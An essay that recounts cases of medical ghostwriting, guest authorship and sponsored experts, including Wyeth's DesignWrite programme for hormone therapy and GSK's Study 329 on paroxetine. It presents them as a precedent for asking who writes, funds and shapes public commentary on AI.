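# Medical ghostwriting as a precedent for undisclosed industry authorship in the AI debate

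## Ghostwriting, guest authorship and sponsored experts

In medical ghostwriting, an undisclosed writer produces a substantial part of an article published under someone else's name, usually that of a physician or an academic. Drug companies commissioned many such articles in the 1990s and 2000s. Public knowledge of the practice comes mostly from company files made public in lawsuits, from former ghostwriters, and from doctors who turned down offers of authorship.

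In 2004 Adriane Fugh-Berman of Georgetown University turned down the byline on a forthcoming paper. Levin's *What's in a name?* reports that the offer came from Rx Communications, a medical communication company (a firm that drug makers hire to draft articles and recruit their named authors) working for AstraZeneca. Rx later sent her a manuscript of nearly 2,500 words, with an abstract, footnotes and a table, on the dangers of taking warfarin, a generic drug against blood clots, together with herbal supplements. AstraZeneca made neither warfarin nor supplements, but it was about to seek approval for a rival drug with fewer interactions, as Fugh-Berman explained in the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A with Dr. Adriane Fugh-Berman* (2009). Some months after she declined, the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* asked her to review a submission, and she recognised nearly the same text under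 another academic's name. The editors rejected it. AstraZeneca and Rx denied ghostwriting and said that Rx had sent her another author's manuscript by mistake. Even if so, Rx had meant to send her some draft, since its covering note asked for any changes within a week.

If Fugh-Berman had signed, she would have been a guest author, someone named as an author who did too little of the work to qualify. Guest authors, also called "honorary authors" in surveys, are usually chosen for their reputation. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the usual standard for authorship. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, it asks every author to contribute substantially to the research, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version, and accept accountability for the whole.

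Ghost and guest authorship often occur together, but either can occur alone. Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues (2009), in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, a debate between a researcher, an editor and professional writers, mention department heads who claim authorship of every paper their department produces. Such a head is a guest author, but the paper may have no ghost author. Other cases are hard to classify. Mathews (2005), in *Ghost Story*, reported on a 2001 article about synthetic vitamin D published under the name of a professor, Alex Brown. A freelance writer, Michael Anello, later displayed the article on his website as a sample of his work. Anello said that a firm working for Abbott Laboratories, which sold a version of the product, had hired him to write the article. Brown agreed that he had received help, and said he had redone part of the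 draft.

Articles of this kind are usually part of a larger publication plan, in which a company arranges its articles, their messages, their named authors and their journals as part of marketing. Sergio Sismondo's *Ghosts in the Machine* quotes a plan whose stated aim was to build "a scientific platform" in the medical journals that would help a company sell an existing drug or bring out another. Pfizer's contractor kept a list of 85 papers for the antidepressant Zoloft, and for some finished case studies it gave the author as "TBD", to be determined. Wyeth ran a similar programme for its hormone products, with dozens of ghostwritten reviews and commentaries, according to *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010). Named authors tend to become involved late. One planner, whom Sismondo heard at a conference and quotes in *Hosts and Guests in the Haunted House*, estimated that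 half of companies show authors only the penultimate draft.

A specialist can also serve a company's purposes without signing text that someone else wrote. A sponsored expert comments publicly on a matter in which a company that pays them or their institution has an interest. The drug industry calls these people "key opinion leaders", and they may write every word themselves and believe all of it. Gac, Tavares and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids*, found that the opioid maker Janssen sorted specialists into "Advocates", "Neutrals" and "Opponents". A company that sorts people this way doesn't need to change anyone's mind, because it can give platforms and research money to those who already agree with it. The public then hears a sincere opinion far more often than it otherwise would.

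### Who wrote, who paid, who decided

A reader may not know who wrote an article, who paid for it, or who decided what to leave out or never publish. Disclosing one of these facts does not reveal the others.

A journal can disclose who funded an article without disclosing who wrote it. In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline supported a special issue of *Psychopharmacology Bulletin* on ten years of its antidepressant paroxetine, and the issue acknowledged the company's "unrestricted educational grant". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010), the issue did not disclose the role of the company and its medical communication company, Scientific Therapeutics Information, in producing and approving the manuscripts. McHenry, a philosopher, has worked as a consultant for a law firm that sues drug makers, and he draws much of his material from that litigation.

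In 1967 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a review that discounted the evidence linking sucrose to heart disease. The review named its authors, who included the nutrition researcher D. Mark Hegsted, but did not disclose that the Sugar Research Foundation had funded it. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) report the funding from internal industry documents in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. They object to the secret funding but do not allege that the review was ghostwritten.

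The decider is the hardest of the three to see. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm et al., 2016) compared the original protocols of clinical trials, approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003, with the articles that followed. In 240 published trials, the protocol gave a company the right to block, or at least to review, what the academic investigators wrote. In 177 of those cases, the article did not mention this right. Industry involvement was often visible, since two-thirds of all the published articles had a company employee among the authors. Twenty-five articles suggested that the investigators had been free of constraints, but the protocols for 18 of them included constraints. The study counted the rights to block and to review together because many protocols were ambiguously worded, so the number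 of true vetoes is unknown, as is how often companies used them.

Sometimes the named author is also kept from seeing the full data. Procter & Gamble asked Aubrey Blumsohn, a bone metabolism researcher based in Britain, to run new tests on old samples from patients in a trial of its osteoporosis drug. Blumsohn did not know which patients had taken the drug. The company hired a writer to prepare the papers, listed Blumsohn as an author, and refused requests for the key to the data. According to Sismondo, Blumsohn eventually saw the data, which showed that the company had cut off the analysis at the point where the drug stopped looking effective.

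Readers cannot check the byline or funding statement of a study that is never published. The sugar foundation paid for a rat experiment whose early results suggested that sucrose and starch affect the body differently, and that sucrose might raise levels of an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. After 27 months, the foundation declined to pay for the last 12 weeks. Kearns and colleagues found no published results and say they do not know why. The researcher may have failed to find other funding, or may have finished the experiment and had nothing publishable.

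### Why companies want an independent name

A company could publish the same arguments under its own name, but doctors would discount them. According to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*, companies have greatly expanded their use of outside experts since the mid to late 1990s because they know physicians are sceptical of messages directly from manufacturers. Gac and colleagues found that the opioid maker Cephalon, in a draft sales presentation from 2005, named peers as the "#1 reason" a doctor changes prescribing habits.

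Laura Miller, on the website PR Watch, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of an internal Merck study of the painkiller Vioxx. Over twelve months, doctors who had attended a lecture by another doctor wrote $623.55 more in Vioxx prescriptions than doctors who had not. The increase was $717.53 for small discussion groups and $165.87 for a meeting with a salesperson. Doctors who accept such invitations may already be keener on the drug, which would inflate all three figures. But that less obviously explains why the increase was about four times as large for the doctor-led events as for the sales meeting.

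These figures concern talks, and signed articles may have less effect by themselves. Gac and colleagues describe a 2006 Janssen analysis in which prescribers who valued opinion leaders got more from attending their events than from reading their papers. The same prescribers tended to read, or to remember reading, articles by people they had heard speak, so talks and articles probably reinforce each other. Articles also have uses that talks lack. Sales representatives hand out reprints as independent confirmation of their claims, and Merck bought 900,000 copies of one Vioxx trial report. Articles can recommend uses of a drug that regulators have not approved and that the company may not advertise. According to a US Senate staff report from Senator Grassley's office, prominent signatories are recruited because they improve an article's chance of publication in important journals.

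Readers rely on an author's name because most of them cannot check the evidence themselves. They assume that a known specialist has read it, has a reputation to lose, and has no stake in the conclusion. A known guest author may not have read the evidence, and an expert with an undisclosed sponsor may have read all of it but still have a stake in the conclusion.

### Reviews and opinion pieces

Marketers have at least as much use for ghostwritten articles that interpret other people's results as for ghostwritten trial reports, though accounts of ghostwriting often concentrate on the trial reports. Through litigation over Vioxx, researchers found 96 published articles that Merck had worked on before publication, of which 24 reported clinical trials and 72 were reviews. Sismondo adds that the reviews often had a single academic author, and that these authors were especially likely to declare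 no support for the work. Fugh-Berman explained the usefulness of such articles in her Center for Health Journalism interview, saying that physicians do not go home and read randomised trials but rely on experts to digest the literature for them.

A conventional review is also easier to slant than a trial report. A trial has a fixed number of patients and a planned outcome, so a critic can compare the article with the protocol. The author of a review chooses which studies to include and how much weight to give each, and two honest specialists may choose differently. The warfarin manuscript shows that a slanted review needs few false claims. Warfarin does interact with some herbs, and the emphasis on those interactions served AstraZeneca. Fugh-Berman believes that if she had rewritten the draft to say the problem was uncommon, the firm would have thanked her and found another author for the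 original version.

Many marketing messages do not mention the drug. Fugh-Berman counts 15 to 25 messages for a typical product, and many of them concern the disease, such as claims that doctors under-diagnose it or that existing treatments are inadequate. Companies may begin spreading these messages seven to ten years before a drug reaches the regulator, when it has only a code number and a journal editor is unlikely to connect such an article with a future product. Editorial checks on these articles are also weaker. Sponsored journal supplements, which often publish reviews, are usually not peer reviewed, according to *Obesity, the Endocannabinoid System, and Bias Arising from Pharmaceutical Sponsorship*.

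Newspapers and websites do not send opinion columns to peer reviewers either. In 2017 the health news site STAT retracted a column praising drug company sales representatives. Robert Yapundich, the physician named as its author, had told the watchdog HealthNewsReview.org that the column was not his idea and that he had not written the first draft. Physics Today's *Should reforms “stamp ghostwriting out” of science communication?* (2017) adds that he had reportedly received more than $300,000 from the drug industry between 2013 and 2016, and that the column carried no disclosure.

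### Acknowledged writing help

Medical journals allow paid writers. Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), someone who only helps with the writing does not qualify as an author, and the authors should acknowledge that person and specify the contribution. Similarly, authors must disclose their use of language models and may not list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The committee expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. Under these rules, the same paid draft could be legitimate help or ghostwriting, depending on whether the authors disclosed the writer's role to readers.

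Five professional writers, including Karen Woolley, argue for acknowledged writing help in a debate with Gøtzsche and colleagues. They say that perhaps only half of medical research results are published in full, and that lack of time to write is one of the main reasons. In their view, writers who know the reporting guidelines get more results published and report them more clearly, especially when the researchers are inexperienced or working in a second language. They compare this help to that of statisticians, whom researchers already pay for skills they lack. One nursing journal decided in 2005 to reject manuscripts by medical writers, but few editors followed. The five think a ban would leave more research unpublished. They propose a checklist on which authors name the writer and the funder and confirm that they controlled the main points and the data themselves.

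Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish researcher, answers in the same debate that nobody can write a scientific paper without judging and interpreting data, so the writer is an author and journals should list writers as such. He also regards "XX provided editorial assistance" as a euphemism for "XX from Company YY wrote the paper". The disagreement comes down to who controls the argument. An acknowledgement describes what happened if the researchers settle the argument and a writer puts it into good prose, but even an accurate one leaves out the main fact if a company settles the argument, commissions a draft and then looks for someone to sign it. Alastair Matheson, who ghosted articles until 2012, argues in *Attribution, advocacy, disposable authors, corporate ghosts and cultural assimilation* that attribution depends on what an article brings to readers' attention, and that small print can leave a misleading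 overall impression. Jay Siwek, a former journal editor, told Levin that disclosures tend to make doctors more confident in the rest of an article. This is an editor's impression rather than an experimental result, but if he is right, acknowledgements may protect sponsors more than readers.

### Why the question arises for AI

The public relies on commentators to interpret AI much as doctors rely on review articles to interpret medical research. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as labs, run many of the tests on their own models and choose which results to release. Few people read the technical reports. Most learn what a new system can do, how dangerous it is and what may come next from journalists, academics, forecasters and newsletter writers, whose conclusions depend on judgement and are seldom peer reviewed. Anyone deciding how far to trust such a commentator has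 reason to ask who wrote the piece, who paid for it, and whether a lab influenced what it left out. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, which an ordinary doctor cannot do with a new drug, but for unreleased models they have little beyond what the lab publishes.

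## Wyeth's ghostwritten articles on hormone therapy

The most detailed public record of a ghostwriting programme concerns Wyeth, a US drug maker, now part of Pfizer, that sold hormones to women during and after menopause. Its leading product was Premarin, an estrogen pill sold since 1942. By the mid-1970s researchers had linked estrogen to cancer of the lining of the womb, and sales fell. Doctors then began adding a second hormone, a progestin, to counter that risk, and in 1995 Wyeth combined the two in one tablet, Prempro. Regulators had first approved Premarin for hot flushes, but by the 1990s its promoters claimed many more benefits for hormone therapy, including protection against heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and tooth loss.

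### How the files became public

More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers they developed while taking Prempro. A federal court in Arkansas handled many of the cases together. Wyeth had to hand over internal documents, and Jim Szaller, a Cleveland lawyer for the women, noticed that many of the documents described how the company got articles into medical journals. Wyeth had marked these documents confidential.

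The journal *PLoS Medicine* and The New York Times asked to join the case to argue for releasing the documents. Ginny Barbour, the journal's chief editor, wrote in its motion that ghostwriting gives company research "a veneer of independence and credibility", as PLOS's *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive* records. Judge William R. Wilson Jr. granted both requests, and a similar one from the women's lawyers, in the Arkansas court's order of 24 July 2009. PLOS later quoted Morgan Welch, an Arkansas lawyer, as saying that Wyeth had not even tried to show good cause for keeping the documents secret. About 1,500 documents became public a week after the order, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps them in a searchable archive. Fugh-Berman, the Georgetown researcher who had turned down the warfarin paper, published the first academic analysis of the documents in 2010.

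### From message to journal

Wyeth hired several medical communication companies between 1996 and 2004, but worked most closely with DesignWrite, of Princeton, New Jersey. Fugh-Berman uses the two companies' correspondence to reconstruct the steps an article usually went through.

Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to discuss publication strategy and draft outlines. Notes from a June 2000 meeting list John Eden, director of the Sydney Menopause Center, as the proposed author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. DesignWrite then wrote a first draft, revised it in response to Wyeth's comments, and sent the second draft to the named author once Wyeth had approved it. DesignWrite included any comments from the author in a third draft, which it helped to submit.

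Some authors saw an outline before a draft existed, but some manuscripts were finished before they had an author. In November 2003 a DesignWrite writer thanked colleagues for approving a set of manuscripts on Totelle, another Wyeth hormone product, and then asked who the authors would be for one of them. The *PLoS Medicine* editors used this email in *Ghostwriting* (2009) to show how the scheme worked.

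DesignWrite's writers also answered the journals' peer reviewers. One reviewer objected to a phrase denying any definitive causal link between estrogen and breast cancer. In a reply presented as the author's, the writers called the suggested revision "not justified" and the interpretation "well documented".

DesignWrite received $25,000 for each of four manuscripts on the HOPE trials, which tested a low-dose version of Prempro. Wyeth assigned it 20 review articles in 1997 at $20,000 each, and the price later rose to $25,000. In a 2003 proposal, the firm quoted $4,000 for a conference abstract and priced editing separately from writing, at $10,000 for a manuscript that the author or another agency had written.

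In 2002 Wyeth's managers told its publication committee to increase the number of positive publications on the company's hormones, and asked for "at least 1 study per month". A committee can only meet such a target by selecting papers for their conclusions. Data could also be selected within a single trial report. In 2003 DesignWrite relayed the marketing team's wish to keep data on metabolic effects out of the main paper on a newer hormone combination, because including them "would cause labeling problems" and make the paper unusable for promotion.

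Counts of the articles differ. DesignWrite claimed more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on the Premarin products between 1997 and 2003. The Nevada Supreme Court put the number of ghostwritten articles at 51 in *Wyeth v. Rowatt* (2010), while ABA Journal's *Wyeth Paid for Articles Promoting Use of Company's Hormone-Replacement Drugs* reports at least 40.

### Three articles and two trials

Until the late 1990s, most evidence on the wider benefits of hormones came from observational studies, which compare women who take hormones with women who do not. Women who take them may already be healthier, so such studies can make a drug look protective when it isn't. Randomised trials avoid this by assigning women to the drug or a placebo by chance. One such trial, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), reported in 1998 that hormones did not prevent cardiovascular events in women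 who already had cardiovascular disease.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a much larger trial, followed 27,000 women past menopause who took estrogen with progestin, estrogen alone or a placebo. In July 2002 researchers stopped the combined-hormone part because the women taking the drugs had higher rates of invasive breast cancer, coronary heart disease and stroke, though they also had fewer fractures. Across everyone enrolled, the risk of breast cancer was 1.24 times that of the placebo group. The plaintiffs' experts in Nevada calculated 4.61 for women who had taken the drugs as directed for more than five years. Wyeth accepted only the lower figure and said its label had already warned of a risk between 1.3 and 2.0 times normal.

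Lori Mosca's article on heart disease appeared in 2000, two years after HERS. It contained the claim that "remarkable consistency among epidemiologic studies" supported a protective role for estrogen, but also the caveat that the lack of confirming randomised trials made general recommendations difficult. A specialist could honestly have held this view in 2000, because HERS had covered only women who were already ill. But DesignWrite's 1997 publication plan, drawn up before the HERS results came out, already included the message that hormones benefited the heart. The trial did not change the message, and another ghostwritten article, from 2003, listed flaws in HERS, such as too few participants to detect an effect.

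In 2002 the *Archives of Internal Medicine* published an article on Alzheimer's disease under the name of the physician Howard Fillit. It advised that hormone therapy start "as early as possible after menopause", before any sign of the disease. The article cited observational studies and laboratory findings. It also presented the lack of good evidence that estrogen helped patients who already had Alzheimer's as a reason to begin sooner. Doctors who followed this advice would put healthy women on the drug for years, for a use that regulators had not approved. In the WHI, the combined hormones worsened cognitive decline in women of 65 and older. Those women were well past menopause, so the result did not directly test an early start.

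Eden's paper on breast cancer is the clearest example of how these articles were produced. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Dr. Archer's Ghost*, Eden first met DesignWrite in 2000, over dinner with one of its representatives and a fellow researcher, David Archer. Wyeth supplied a project assignment with references, a timetable and topics, including "why progestins may not be responsible" for breast cancer in women on hormone therapy. The *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published the article in May 2003. The WHI had stopped its trial of this drug combination ten months earlier, yet the article still described epidemiological results as "inconsistent" and said that laboratory work had given no basis for blaming progestin. Senator Grassley's letter to Wyeth notes that the article had an acknowledgements section but mentioned neither its original writer nor Wyeth's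 support. Other authors then cited it, including a Wyeth employee, Ginger Constantine. In *In re Prempro* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit remarked that these citations helped the article become part of the body of reliable medical data.

### Commentaries, letters and supplements

In addition to full-length reviews, DesignWrite's 1997 plan recommended mini-reviews, case reports, editorials, letters and comments, on the grounds that journals publish short pieces quickly and influential physicians read them. Editors usually do not send commentaries to peer reviewers. Commentators can also tell doctors what to do, while trial reports mostly describe what happened.

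Short pieces and reviews could also cover questions that no trial had answered. One slide presentation in the files contains instructions to identify "data gaps" and "fill the gap with review papers". Scientists would normally fill such a gap with a study. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, had told Wyeth that it needed a large, long-term study of the combined hormones, but an internal document described such studies as expensive, slow and unpredictable. A study of the breast cancer risk would have taken eight or nine years. A review cost $20,000 and its conclusion was predictable.

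Wyeth had even more control over supplements, which are separately bound issues that carry a journal's name. In April 2001, Wyeth and DesignWrite held an "Expert Forum on Breast Cancer Health" in Philadelphia. They invited the speakers, assigned their topics and set the key messages, including that the evidence linking hormones to breast cancer was weak. DesignWrite turned the speakers' slides into articles for a supplement to *Women's Health in Primary Care*. Jamie Durocher of Wyeth's marketing department suggested that the accompanying patient handout mention that women on hormones who get cancer have "a less virulent" kind. The published handout told patients that such women tend to have smaller, less aggressive tumours, which Fugh-Berman says is false.

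The meeting, the supplement and its accreditation for doctors' continuing education cost Wyeth $413,140.60, or a little over $3 for each of the 128,000 physicians who received a copy. Readers could take a test for credit. One question asked why doctors had avoided giving hormones to breast cancer survivors, and the answer that best matched the text was an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that hormones would reawaken cancer cells. The supplement acknowledged an educational grant from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite.

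### How the named authors behaved

Some authors readily signed the articles. Gloria Bachmann, an associate dean at a New Jersey medical school, told DesignWrite that it had produced "an A plus article", and the review appeared under Bachmann's name almost unchanged, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Doctors Behaving Badly* (2009).

Sandra Leiblum, who shared the byline with Bachmann on a different article, about menopause and sexuality, was more demanding. Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, had explained the arrangement to her in an email: "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" Leiblum wrote back to ask whether this meant being more of an editor than a writer. When the material arrived, she found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones as opposed to relationships, and she agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite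 had made numerous changes. The changes improved the article, but the published version still linked estrogen loss to poorer self-image and diminished desire. This served Wyeth's 2003 plan, which called for messages on the benefits of hormones for "skin and sexual health".

DesignWrite told one of its writers that a third author's additions would "probably have to stay no matter what". The author later tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor.

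Barbara Sherwin, a McGill University psychologist who studied hormones and memory, was the sole named author of a 2000 review of treatments for memory loss. Mittleman testified in 2006 that a DesignWrite writer had written it. The Toronto Star reporter Stuart Laidlaw found that DesignWrite had faxed Sherwin a text 18 months before publication with a request to "review the enclosed outline", according to PLOS's *Mining the ghostwriting documents results in university investigation*. Sherwin denies that anyone else wrote the review, and told Maclean's, for *The murky world of academic ghostwriting*, that Mittleman had only typed and formatted Sherwin's own notes and had seemed to be working for the journal. The fax fits either account, since an outline could have come from a DesignWrite writer or from those notes.

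McGill reprimanded Sherwin for not acknowledging editorial help. The university never released its findings, but Richard Janda, a law professor who advised Sherwin during the inquiry, says it accepted that nobody else had shaped the content and that Sherwin could not have known of Wyeth's role. In 2009 Sherwin had issued a statement regretting the failure to make clear that others had contributed. Sherwin later said that the university's public relations staff wrote it.

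Fugh-Berman found no evidence that authors were paid for authoring the articles, but they did gain a publication. Christine Laine, editor of the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *Ghosts in the medical machine* (2009) that academics win promotion partly on the number of their papers, so another one "without a lot of personal investment is really tempting".

### The defence that the author agreed

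Wyeth and DesignWrite did not deny that paid writers had helped, but argued that the authors agreed with the texts and could change them. Michael Platt, DesignWrite's president, said the authors had "complete editorial control over the scientific and medical content", which independent peer reviewers then checked. Joseph Camardo, a senior vice president at Wyeth, told the Inquirer that the authors were unpaid, "had the final say", and had reflected the scientific understanding of the time. DesignWrite later told Maclean's that the amount of help did not matter as long as the physician had final approval. The Wall Street Journal has since defended an AI-drafted column on similar grounds.

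Leiblum's experience supports part of this defence, as does that of the author whose additions had to stay. Authors could refuse to sign, and a determined author could get a text corrected. But according to a New York Times account summarised in KFF Health News' *Sen. Grassley Sends Letters to Wyeth, Medical Communications Firm*, a company tracking report listed ten articles whose manuscripts Wyeth had completed before the named author saw them, and any changes needed the company's final approval. At a 2002 meeting, staff agreed that an author could shorten a paper on bone loss and make it more practical, provided it still presented hormones as the most cost-effective prevention. When another author sent a manuscript to a journal "unilaterally", DesignWrite supplied an updated draft and asked for its revisions to be included where possible.

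An author's final say applied only to the published article, and the author's corrections did not necessarily reach later versions of the same draft. In 1999 a colleague asked Gerald Burr of Wyeth whether the company could reuse papers it had already commissioned. Burr answered that it could not simply change the name, "but you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". The method was to give the new authors DesignWrite's draft from before the first author modified it, because Wyeth owned that draft but not the published article.

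Even if every author sincerely agreed with every word, the articles would still have overstated how many specialists had reached the view on their own, because Wyeth settled on it first and then looked for people to sign the articles. Wyeth has since changed its policy and, according to the Inquirer, now names all contributors.

Camardo's appeal to the science of the time is strongest for articles published before July 2002, when many specialists did believe in the benefits. It is much weaker for Eden's paper, which came out after the WHI results. Camardo also leaves out Wyeth's part in keeping the science uncertain. According to the Nevada judges, company documents showed a policy of not supporting breast cancer studies. In 1995, Wyeth agreed to share mammograms from its earlier studies with a British scientist on condition that the scientist accept a Wyeth committee's views in any serious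 disagreement over publication. However, Wyeth did supply its drugs for the WHI, the trial that did the most to refute its claims.

Peer review was a weaker check than Platt suggested, because the reviewers' objections went to DesignWrite. For the breast health supplement, the firm asked Wyeth's marketing department to comment on the reviews. One of those reviewers later became the named author of another ghostwritten article.

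The Eighth Circuit judges called the practice "lawful, though questionable". According to *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), the law professors Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens have since challenged that description, arguing that guest authorship amounts to fraud.

### How far the evidence reaches

These documents all come from one company, so they are not evidence of how common such programmes were elsewhere. Lawyers suing the company found them, and files picked to prove misconduct will contain less of the ordinary, blameless correspondence. The *PLoS Medicine* editors cautioned that not every paper in the archive was ghostwritten. Fugh-Berman discloses having been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but says nobody paid for the analysis itself. Some tables in the analysis rest on an unpublished manuscript by Szaller, the plaintiffs' lawyer. Others can check the quotations because the documents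 are public, but it is harder to check what the selection left out.

The effect on patients is even less certain. Fugh-Berman concludes that the marketing messages "almost certainly" contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women with no medical need for them, but no study measured how many prescriptions the articles produced. Hormone therapy was already popular in the 1980s, before DesignWrite's programme began, and Wyeth also promoted it through television advertising and sales representatives. After the WHI results, prescriptions for the standard dose of the combined hormones fell by 80 percent. That suggests many doctors would give up a favourable view once a large trial contradicted it, although some of the fall may have come from patients switching to the lower-dose version Wyeth brought out afterwards. The lawsuits did not settle the question either, because they were about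 whether Wyeth had tested its drugs and warned of the cancer risk.

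## Study 329: the trial of paroxetine in teenagers

Most of Wyeth's articles were reviews and commentaries, which have no protocol to check them against. Critics had the protocol for Study 329, GlaxoSmithKline's trial in teenagers of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the US), and used it to show that the published report had changed the outcome measures.

The *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* (JAACAP) published the results in July 2001 under 22 names, with Martin Keller, chairman of psychiatry at Brown University, listed first. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan et al., 2001) concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. But paroxetine had not clearly beaten placebo on any outcome in the protocol.

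### The protocol

Keller and colleagues proposed the trial in 1992 to SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000. Between 1994 and 1997, investigators at 12 psychiatric centres in the US and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. They randomly assigned 93 patients to paroxetine, 95 to the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 to placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and every patient also had weekly supportive sessions.

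The protocol set two primary outcomes for judging whether the drug worked. Both used the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), on which a clinician scores a patient from 0 to 52, with higher scores for worse depression. The first was the average fall in score, and the planners considered a four-point advantage over placebo large enough to matter to patients. The second was the proportion of patients who "responded", meaning that their score ended at 8 or below or fell by at least half. The six secondary outcomes included other depression ratings, questionnaires on daily functioning, and relapses after the first eight weeks.

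The company broke the blind in October 1997, so its staff could see who had taken which drug. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on any of the eight outcomes.

### How the outcomes changed

Outcome switching means replacing a protocol's outcomes with others, usually more favourable, without telling readers. In *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) traced outcome switching in Study 329 through documents that GSK had to hand over in a lawsuit. The plaintiffs' law firm had hired Jureidini, an Australian psychiatrist, to review the data. Mansfield, who had seen none of the confidential files, checked that the article relied only on public ones.

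The p values below are for comparisons of paroxetine with placebo. A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p value is 0.05 or below.

| Outcome | In the protocol | In the 2001 paper | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in total HAM-D score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (HAM-D of 8 or below, or halved) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
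| K-SADS-L depression scale, nine items | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Average global improvement rating | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Autonomous functioning checklist | Secondary | Without figures | 0.15 |
| Self-perception profile | Secondary | Without figures | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact scale | Secondary | Without figures | 0.46 |
| Relapse in the continuation phase | Secondary | No | 0.24, favouring placebo |
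| HAM-D of 8 or below | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| HAM-D depressed mood item | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| Rated "much" or "very much" improved | No | Yes | 0.02 |

All four significant results came from outcomes outside the protocol. Company staff had tested at least 19 of these in addition to the protocol's eight, so paroxetine succeeded on four of at least 27. With 27 tests, an ineffective drug would on average produce one or two significant differences by chance. Four is more than that, but these four overlap heavily. Two are single questions about low mood, and all four describe the same patients at the end of the same treatment. If the paroxetine group had happened to look better on one, it would probably have looked better on the others.

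Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared the extra depression outcomes "a priori", and the company's internal report refers to an analysis plan from before the unblinding. Nobody outside the company has seen this plan. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, who reanalysed the whole trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of it without success. Jureidini and colleagues found no document that mentioned the K-SADS-L mood item as an outcome until eight months after the company broke the blind. James McCafferty, a GSK scientist and one of the 22 authors, explained the search for extra outcomes in testimony: "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

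The most misleading switch involved two similar outcomes. The protocol counted patients as responders if their final score was 8 or below or had at least halved. When only those who scored 8 or below were counted, the totals were 57 of 90 patients on paroxetine and 40 of 87 on placebo, a significant difference. The protocol's definition added three patients to the paroxetine total and eight to the placebo total, and the difference was no longer significant. Early drafts called the stricter outcome "remission". A reviewer for the medical journal *JAMA*, which rejected the paper in 1999, noted that the definitions of remission and response overlapped. The next version, written for JAACAP, dropped the word "remission" but kept the result, placing it where readers would expect the figures for response.

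The published text lists "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)" among the four results on which paroxetine beat placebo. This is false, and the paper's table on the next page gives a p value of 0.11 for response. Defenders of the paper have pointed to that table, which reports its eight outcomes accurately. The discussion section also states that paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on total HAM-D score, though it does not mention response. A careful reader could therefore have caught the false sentence, but nothing in the paper showed that four of its outcomes came from outside the protocol.

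### Who wrote it, and what the company thought

In spring 1998 the company hired Scientific Therapeutics Information, the firm later involved in the special issue on paroxetine, to turn its internal trial report into a journal article. This account comes from *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025), a court filing against the journal's owner and publisher. George Murgatroyd is a lawyer who had earlier represented families whose children killed themselves or were badly injured in suicide attempts while taking Paxil. The filing is one side's case, but it draws on depositions that Murgatroyd took from the main authors. According to the filing, Sally Laden of Scientific Therapeutics Information wrote the first draft and sent it to Keller and McCafferty, and at least ten of the psychiatrists on the byline made no comments. McHenry likewise concludes that the firm's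 writer produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The organisation Healthy Skepticism has posted a copy of the published article, colour-coded to show which passages were already in the first draft.

The authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten. Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides* (2026) reports that Laden and Keller contradicted each other under oath about the first draft. The Study 329 article partly disclosed Laden's role by thanking her for "editorial assistance", a phrase Gøtzsche regards as a euphemism for writing the paper.

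In a 1998 position paper from GSK's files, staff considered it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not shown the drug to work, because this would harm paroxetine's profile. Their aim, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), was "to effectively manage the dissemination of these data". In February 2001, five months before publication, an employee wrote that the company had planned extensive media work "until we actually viewed the results".

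According to Murgatroyd, Keller learned of the 1998 paper in 2004 and emailed GSK to ask, if the company had thought the study negative in 1998, "why did we deem the study positive in 2001?" If so, Keller, the lead author, had not known the company's own view of the trial. In 2003, he and some colleagues had defended the article by saying that they believed in the drug and that the HAM-D had been the wrong scale. Such confirmation bias may explain the search for other outcomes, but Jureidini and colleagues argue that it does not explain why the article confused remission with response, or why nobody corrected flaws that reviewers had pointed out.

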